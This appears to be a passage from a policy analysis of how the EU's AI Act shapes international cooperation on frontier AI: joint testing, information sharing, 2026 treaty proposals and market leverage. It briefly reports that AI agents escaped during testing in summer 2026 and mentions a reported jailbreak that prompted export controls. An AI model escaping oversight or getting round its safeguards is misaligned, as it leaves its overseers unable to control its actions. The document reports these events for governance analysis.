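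Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's part in all three tests. Singapore and the UK had leading roles and ran models in every one. The AI Office has a documented role in two, ran models in one and led none. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues found no later joint test up to October 2026.

The network has turned to written guidance instead. In July 2026 it completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The guide builds mainly on an American document from NIST. A footnote cites the EU's Code of Practice, which requires evaluators to show that their results are valid and reproducible. The guide does not cover agents, adversarial testing or the interpretation of results. The problems at OpenAI and Anthropic that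 summer were with test environments for agents. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Accepting another country's evaluation

The Act could support a more practical offer, in which the AI Office would accept a partner's evaluation of a model instead of repeating it. This would help the Office a great deal because it has so few staff.

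Suppose the British institute tests Larkfield's new model for hacking ability before its release in Europe. The EU could not accept a British "pass", because the AI Act has neither a recognition procedure nor a pass mark for models. But the Act does not prevent the Office from using the test as evidence. The Office would need to know which version the institute tested, whether safeguards were on, which settings it chose and what the transcripts contain. The Office could then repeat one task in ten and, if the results matched, rely on the British results for the rest.

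The joint tests show why test results need checking. If an AI judge passes an agent on 50 of 100 tasks and human reviewers would disagree with 23 of its 100 verdicts, the human score could be anywhere from 27 to 73. Two institutes could therefore report very different results for the same model without either making a mistake, so they would need to agree on judges and settings first.

The British institute also depends on companies' goodwill. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the company gives the institute priority access to its frontier models. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) points out that the institute handles companies' proprietary information, while the EU AI Office is a regulator. A company might stop inviting British testers if their findings could lead to an EU fine.

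If Larkfield holds a copy of the report, the Commission could demand it under Article 91, and the British institute would not have to break any promise. But Larkfield might then ask the institute not to put its findings in writing. It would be safer for all three to agree before the test that the AI Office will receive the results.

The EU's existing talks on mutual recognition concern products that contain AI, not general-purpose models. In December 2025 the EU and Canada agreed to explore mutual recognition of safety checks on such products, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). They plan to follow the AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems, so there will be few checks to recognise until the postponed rules for those systems start. For general-purpose models, they promised only closer contact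 between Canada's AI safety institute and the AI Office.

### Sharing confidential findings

Article 78(5), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces, allows the Commission and the member states to give confidential information to other countries on these conditions:

1. The exchange is necessary.
2. It complies with relevant international and trade agreements.
3. The recipients are "regulatory authorities of third countries".
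4. The two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

Even then, the Commission may share the information but does not have to.

The third condition is a problem for the network, because most of its members, including Britain's institute, are not regulators. The Commission could argue for a broad reading of the condition, but a developer would probably object to having its files sent to London. South Korea may be an easier partner, because its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and a ministry there has powers over AI companies.

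No arrangement under Article 78(5) for general-purpose models appears to exist. The closest candidate is the AI Office's administrative arrangement with Singapore from November 2024. The European Commission announced that it covers information exchange, joint testing and shared tools, but did not mention confidential company information. The EU's memorandum with Canada covers AI cooperation more generally. *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026) describes collaboration between the AI Office and the British institute, but the signed arrangement it names is with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and concerns online platforms.

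The Commission has arranged for regulators to share confidential information in other fields. Since 2017 a confidentiality commitment has allowed the American medicines regulator to send its European counterparts full inspection reports, including trade secrets. Those regulators had already worked together for years and both inspected factories, whereas only a few countries have a body that does the AI Office's job.

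An arrangement with Seoul could start with a few kinds of information, such as incident reports, the conclusions of the AI Office's own tests and orders to a provider. The Office could leave out model parameters and exact test questions, which are dangerous to share and which a partner rarely needs. In February 2026, members of the network were still discussing what evaluators should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as hacking datasets. The Commission would also have to protect its own cases, because the European Commission's *Recital 167* gives effective enforcement and national security as reasons for secrecy.

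Warnings may be possible sooner, because Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. It creates no new right and may cover only cooperation between member states, but the Commission could cite it if it wanted to warn Australia that an AI agent had entered a government computer there.

### What the law added

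Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States endorsed the Hiroshima code along with the EU, though they have no law comparable to the AI Act. Singapore and Britain did more than the EU in the joint tests. Britain and the United States also agreed to test models together and share access to them (UK AISI, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*), which the EU has not publicly promised anyone. Australia signed memoranda on sharing information with both Canada and the UK in 2026.

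The dates support the same conclusion. The EU joined the network and signed the arrangement with Singapore in November 2024, nine months before model providers had any duties under the AI Act. The Act helped indirectly, because the Commission set up the AI Office largely to implement it, and without the Office the EU would have had no obvious body to represent it.

The AI Act also made it harder for the AI Office to share information abroad. Britain's institute can share a finding with Washington if its agreements with the company and the American side allow it. The AI Office holds information that companies had to provide, so it must meet every condition in Article 78 before sharing it. These limits are reasonable, since companies would resist a regulator that passed on their secrets, but they make the AI Office one of the institutions least free to share information, even though it has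 the strongest right to obtain it.

The law matters more when a company stops cooperating. If Google ended its agreement with Britain, the British institute could not compel access, while the Commission could still order it under Article 92. The AI Office has not publicly used that power, so its advantage is still mostly theoretical. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were backed by the threat of a fine, which is not possible under the Hiroshima code, but American regulators reportedly sent both companies their own demands.

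## The 2026 proposals for a binding agreement on frontier AI

The Hiroshima code and the testing network commit the EU to very little. Between June and November 2026, company heads and politicians proposed agreements that would go further, and some wanted legally binding rules. As of early December, no government appears to have announced formal negotiations on any of these proposals.

### From a lunch in Évian to a stability board

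On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led group of countries to set international rules and standards for AI. Amodei suggested that its members cooperate on access to frontier models and trade chips with one another, but not with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum that would agree on testing standards and impartially assess what models can do. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, accepted that the United States could lead, but the lunch produced no commitments.

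Carney compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*. The G20 countries set up the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it for seven years. Its members include central banks, finance ministries, regulators and the European Commission. Its standards have no legal force, but members apply them through their own laws and review one another's progress.

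By September the Canadian government was calling its proposed body a "technology stability board", which would evaluate models before their release. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had discussed it with his G7 counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The consultancy Eurasia Group had earlier proposed a similar "Geotechnology Stability Board". The November open letter that urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully also asked them to support Canada's plan, Uuk reports.

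Solomon's board would have a role in testing AI models, whereas its namesake, the Financial Stability Board, does not examine banks. The Financial Stability Board names the banks whose failure could endanger the world economy and recommends stricter rules for them, but national supervisors carry out the examinations. If an AI board tested models itself, it would need access to them, and the EU is one of the few members that could compel a company to give it. If the board only wrote the tests, the AI Office could run them under its existing powers. That might suit the Office, because the AI Act doesn't contain a test.

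### "Pace the frontier"

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging rival developers to improve their models more slowly. He also asked them to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and to seek an antitrust exemption from Washington, because an agreement among competitors to slow down may break competition law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

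Four days later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, used Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" in her annual State of the Union speech. She argued that if the people developing the technology think it is time to slow down on self-improving models, the EU should think so too. She promised to bring the leading developers together, but did not name any or give a date. She also wanted to "team up on model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security" with partners such as Canada and the United Kingdom (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*).

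The written pledges are more modest than the speech. In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promises to discuss with developers how Europe can support the industry's own efforts, and to "continue working" with partners. Neither pledge involves a treaty or a limit on training. Risto Uuk told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines and no answer to what it would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Her complaint bears on the form of any agreement, because if governments merely support a pace that the companies choose, the companies can choose a faster one next year without breaking a promise.

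### A treaty like those on nuclear weapons

Some members of the European Parliament went further in their debate on 22 October. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would build binding rules on the Hiroshima process and include both the United States and China, Soares reports. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wanted the EU to convene a global forum with both countries. Axel Voss wanted his inspection regime to be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Earlier that month, the Parliament's Committee on Constitutional Affairs had backed a call for an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

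These MEPs disagree with Amodei about China. His coalition would keep advanced chips from China, which would then have little reason to accept limits on the models it can still build. Lagodinsky's treaty would need China's consent and inspectors whom both China and the United States were willing to let into their data centres. Nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, which relatively few sites hold. AI inspectors would have to establish what chips were computing as well as where they were, because thousands of data centres do ordinary work on the kinds of chips used to train AI models.

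The Parliament can't open negotiations itself, so for now the MEPs' ideas are appeals to the Commission.

### American refusal and Chinese encouragement

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had stated the US position in February: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 1 September, he launched the Carolina Principles at a G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Two days later, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules* that Canada was not persuaded.

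France, which held the G7 presidency, then made a smaller proposal, under which G7 countries would coordinate their safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about risks and incidents through a high-level working group. The Trump administration blocked the plan, according to Echikson and Bologa (2026) in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* The plan contained no limits on development and asked for little more than the testing network already does. Since the administration rejected it, it seems unlikely to accept Lagodinsky's treaty.

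Trump restated his position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He called AI "super intelligence" and "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, quotes him as against "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist regulation". If Anadolu's version is right, Trump left himself room to accept American rules. Euronews' headline, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), also fits that version.

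Xi Jinping said in Shenzhen that AI should remain under human control. He also urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So far this support has required no concessions from Beijing. After Carney met Xi on 17 November, Canada reported that the two countries would cooperate more closely on governing AI, but its account named no coordinating body or timetable.

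The EU can test how serious Chinese support is, because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba must comply with the AI Act for any general-purpose model they offer in Europe. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities without official approval. If the Commission demanded a Chinese developer's training records, Beijing would have to decide whether to let the company answer, and a full reply would be better evidence of its intentions than a speech.

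### The June access block

On 12 June, five days before the lunch in Évian, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models at the time. It cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply.

European customers lost access to the models, and no European authority took part in the decision. The block was temporary for at least some users. The EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 by September. But the Commission can't make a company offer a model in Europe, and it would have had no remedy if Washington had kept the controls in place. An agreement among governments without the United States would have the same weakness. Its members could agree to test American models jointly and then find that they needed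 an American licence to do so.

The two legal systems could also conflict directly. If the Commission ordered a provider to hand over a model's parameters and American export controls prohibited sending them abroad, the provider would have to break one law or the other. European testers could avoid the problem by working at the company's premises in the United States, although the company might need permission for that too.

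The episode fits poorly with Trump's speech in Shenzhen. His own officials had withdrawn two models from every customer in the world because they thought the models were dangerous, a more drastic step than anything in the French plan. The administration seems to object less to controls on AI than to sharing control with other governments.

Europe is more exposed because it has a small share of frontier developers. When von der Leyen gave her speech, sceptical MEPs pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Von der Leyen answered that Europe could gain the most from frontier technology without developing it. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe would still need considerable technical depth, because frontier expertise includes the ability to evaluate models.

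Relying on foreign models also weakens the EU's bargaining position. Once European hospitals and factories depend on an American model, the Commission will find it much harder to threaten its provider with a ban.

### Europe's reply that America will come round

Henna Virkkunen thinks American rules are coming whatever the administration wants. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, describes her interview with Axios in Chapel Hill, the same week Kratsios launched his principles there. Virkkunen said that Europe regulates in advance, while in the United States rules "are often coming with the court cases", and she counted hundreds of state-level rules. Stan compares this with Meta's August settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day.

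That settlement concerns social media and binds one company. A California law of September 2025 supports Virkkunen's argument better, because it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Both duties resemble commitments in the Code of Practice. But the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so the EU could not conclude a binding agreement with California, even though Americans may end up nearly as well protected as Europeans.

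Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU then renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that a weaker Trump would make one more likely. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

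Echikson and Bologa found European officials and analysts wary of expecting too much. They quote an analysis by Javier Carbonell of the European Policy Centre, who points out that Trump keeps extensive foreign policy powers and his veto over legislation. Congress could pass a law on testing frontier models, and could override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers, but it could not make him negotiate a treaty. Unless Trump changes his mind, the EU probably has to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029.

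The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, so Trump will chair the forum where France failed. Britain will hold the G20 presidency that year, and its government plans to make AI central to the presidency and to seek shared principles and standards.

Others would rather start without the United States. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa where policy advisers argued for a coalition of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada. One participant doubted that a call from Carney for a pause in development would change anything. In Shenzhen, Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk" but proposed a modest start, in which governments would work out ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents.

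### An agreement with four clauses

In a hypothetical agreement, the EU, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom adopt four clauses for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Each party promises to make developers notify it of large training runs and test their models before release. It also promises to share the incident reports it receives with the other parties, and to make developers slow or stop training if the parties jointly decide that the risk has become too great.

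| Clause | AI Act article behind it | Could the EU promise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify large training runs | Article 52 | Now, for models that companies intend to sell in the EU |
| Test before release | Article 55 | Now, if companies do the testing. New law, if release must wait for official approval |
| Share incident reports | Article 55 for receiving them, Article 78 for sharing them | Now, for yearly totals. Full reports need a confidentiality arrangement with each partner |
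| Slow or stop training | None. Article 93, on market withdrawal, is the nearest | No, for training outside Europe |

**Notification.** The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission is early enough if training takes months, but 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass 10^25 operations in less than three days. A company that decided on such a run late could finish it before the notice was due. A partner might ask for notice before training begins. The Commission already expects providers to estimate their compute before training, but it would need an amendment to fine a company that met the two-week deadline. The clause would also miss models that a company trains only for its own research.

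**Testing.** The EU could promise today that companies will test their models, because Article 55 of the AI Act already requires it. The Act does not require official approval before release, so if the EU's partners wanted a model kept off the market until Solomon's board had finished reviewing it, Parliament and the Council would have to add an approval procedure. The Digital Omnibus took them eight months, and it mostly gave companies more time to comply. A law that let officials delay releases would meet far more resistance.

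The parties could easily promise yearly incident totals and short warnings. Full incident reports could follow once the Commission had made arrangements with regulators in the partner countries, though Canada and Britain would first have to decide which bodies will regulate frontier models. A harder problem is that lawyers disagree about whether providers must report incidents involving models still in testing. The agents that escaped in summer 2026 did so during testing. The parties could settle this among themselves by stating in the clause that it covers testing. The EU would then need to amend the AI Act, unless the Court of Justice had by then adopted the Commission's reading that the Act already requires such reports.

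**Slowing or stopping.** The AI Act puts no cap on training, so the Commission would have to rely on its power to take models off the European market. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary Californian developer, is training a model in Texas that the four parties consider too dangerous. The Commission could keep the finished model out of Europe, but Larkfield could still train it, use it in its own laboratories and sell it in the United States.

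If the model were already on sale in Europe, the Commission might try a bolder argument. It can order a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it regards later training as work on the same model, so it could claim the power to order a pause in training. Larkfield would reply that it had offered to withdraw the model from Europe and that the Commission had no authority over the rest, and a court might well agree.

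New legislation would get the EU part of the way. From December 2027 the EU will ban goods made with forced labour at any stage and in any country, so lawmakers have already accepted that they can ban a product because of how a company made it abroad. They could also ban any model whose developer had exceeded an agreed limit on training, and the EU could then promise that nobody would sell such a model in Europe. To keep that promise, it would have to know how much compute a developer in Texas had used, and the AI Office currently has only the company's own records.

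The Commission could help with a voluntary slowdown more quickly through competition law. Amodei asked for an American antitrust exemption, but an agreement among the leading developers to slow down could also break EU rules against cartels. The Commission enforces those rules, and a 2003 regulation allows it to declare, in the public interest, that a particular agreement does not infringe them. If von der Leyen's meeting with the developers takes place, such a declaration may be the most useful thing she can offer, though a company could still abandon the slowdown at any time.

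The EU could probably sign the first three clauses without its member states, but it would be on weaker ground with the fourth.

### What access to the European market is worth

The Commission's influence over foreign developers depends on how much they want to sell in Europe. In August, ChatGPT received a designation under the Digital Services Act reserved for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. European regulators and laws have already affected when and how several AI products were released.

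| Product | What the company did | How long Europeans waited |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI added an age check and let users object to training on their data, after the privacy authority had blocked the service | About four weeks |
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | Google left the EU out of a launch in 180 countries and talked to the Irish privacy regulator | Two months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | Apple held it back, blaming the Digital Markets Act | Five months |
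| OpenAI's video generator Sora, 2024–25 | OpenAI left out the EU at first | Under three months |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images, 2024 | Meta's licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | No release under the standard licence |

In four of these cases the companies came to Europe within half a year, which suggests that they did not want to give up the market. However, they had to change fairly little. OpenAI had to add some controls and notices, and a few days before ChatGPT returned to Italy it let users everywhere switch off their chat history so that it would not use their conversations for training. The EU hopes for this kind of result, where companies adopt one set of practices worldwide.

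By contrast, the EU had little leverage over Meta, which gave its Llama models away and so lost hardly any direct income by excluding Europeans. It would have similarly little leverage over any other developer that publishes its models for free, as several Chinese companies do. People in Europe could also download such a model from a server elsewhere, even if its licence excluded them.

All five cases date from before the AI Act's model duties began, and most concerned privacy or competition law. There is less evidence on the model duties, and the best of it is that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice. But complying with a reporting duty is a very small burden for these companies, while the last of the four clauses could be a heavy one.

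Say Larkfield has a turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. Testing and incident reports cost it €100 million a year, and it would pay that without much thought to keep €8 billion in sales. Now the EU insists that it stop training for six months. Larkfield's rivals carry on, and it expects to lose a quarter of its customers worldwide:

0.25 × €40 billion = €10 billion

That is more than its entire European business, and the largest fine the Commission could impose is 3 percent of turnover, or €1.2 billion. Larkfield would leave Europe and keep training. A real company would compare profits instead of sales and would also worry about its reputation, but the threat of losing one market will rarely change what a company does in the others.

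The result changes if other countries join the EU. If Japan accounted for another 10 percent of Larkfield's sales, and Britain and Canada together for 5 percent, the EU and these three countries would represent 35 percent of its sales, or €14 billion, and Larkfield would do better to stop training. If its main rivals also had to stop, Larkfield would lose fewer customers by pausing, and the European market alone might be enough to make pausing the better choice.

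The calculation assumes that Washington will not intervene, although it did when the Commission fined Google. It also assumes that all four governments are ready to take the model away from their own companies and hospitals. If Japan decided that it could not, the remaining parties would represent 25 percent of Larkfield's sales, or €10 billion. The pause would cost the company exactly that amount, so Larkfield would have no financial reason to stop.
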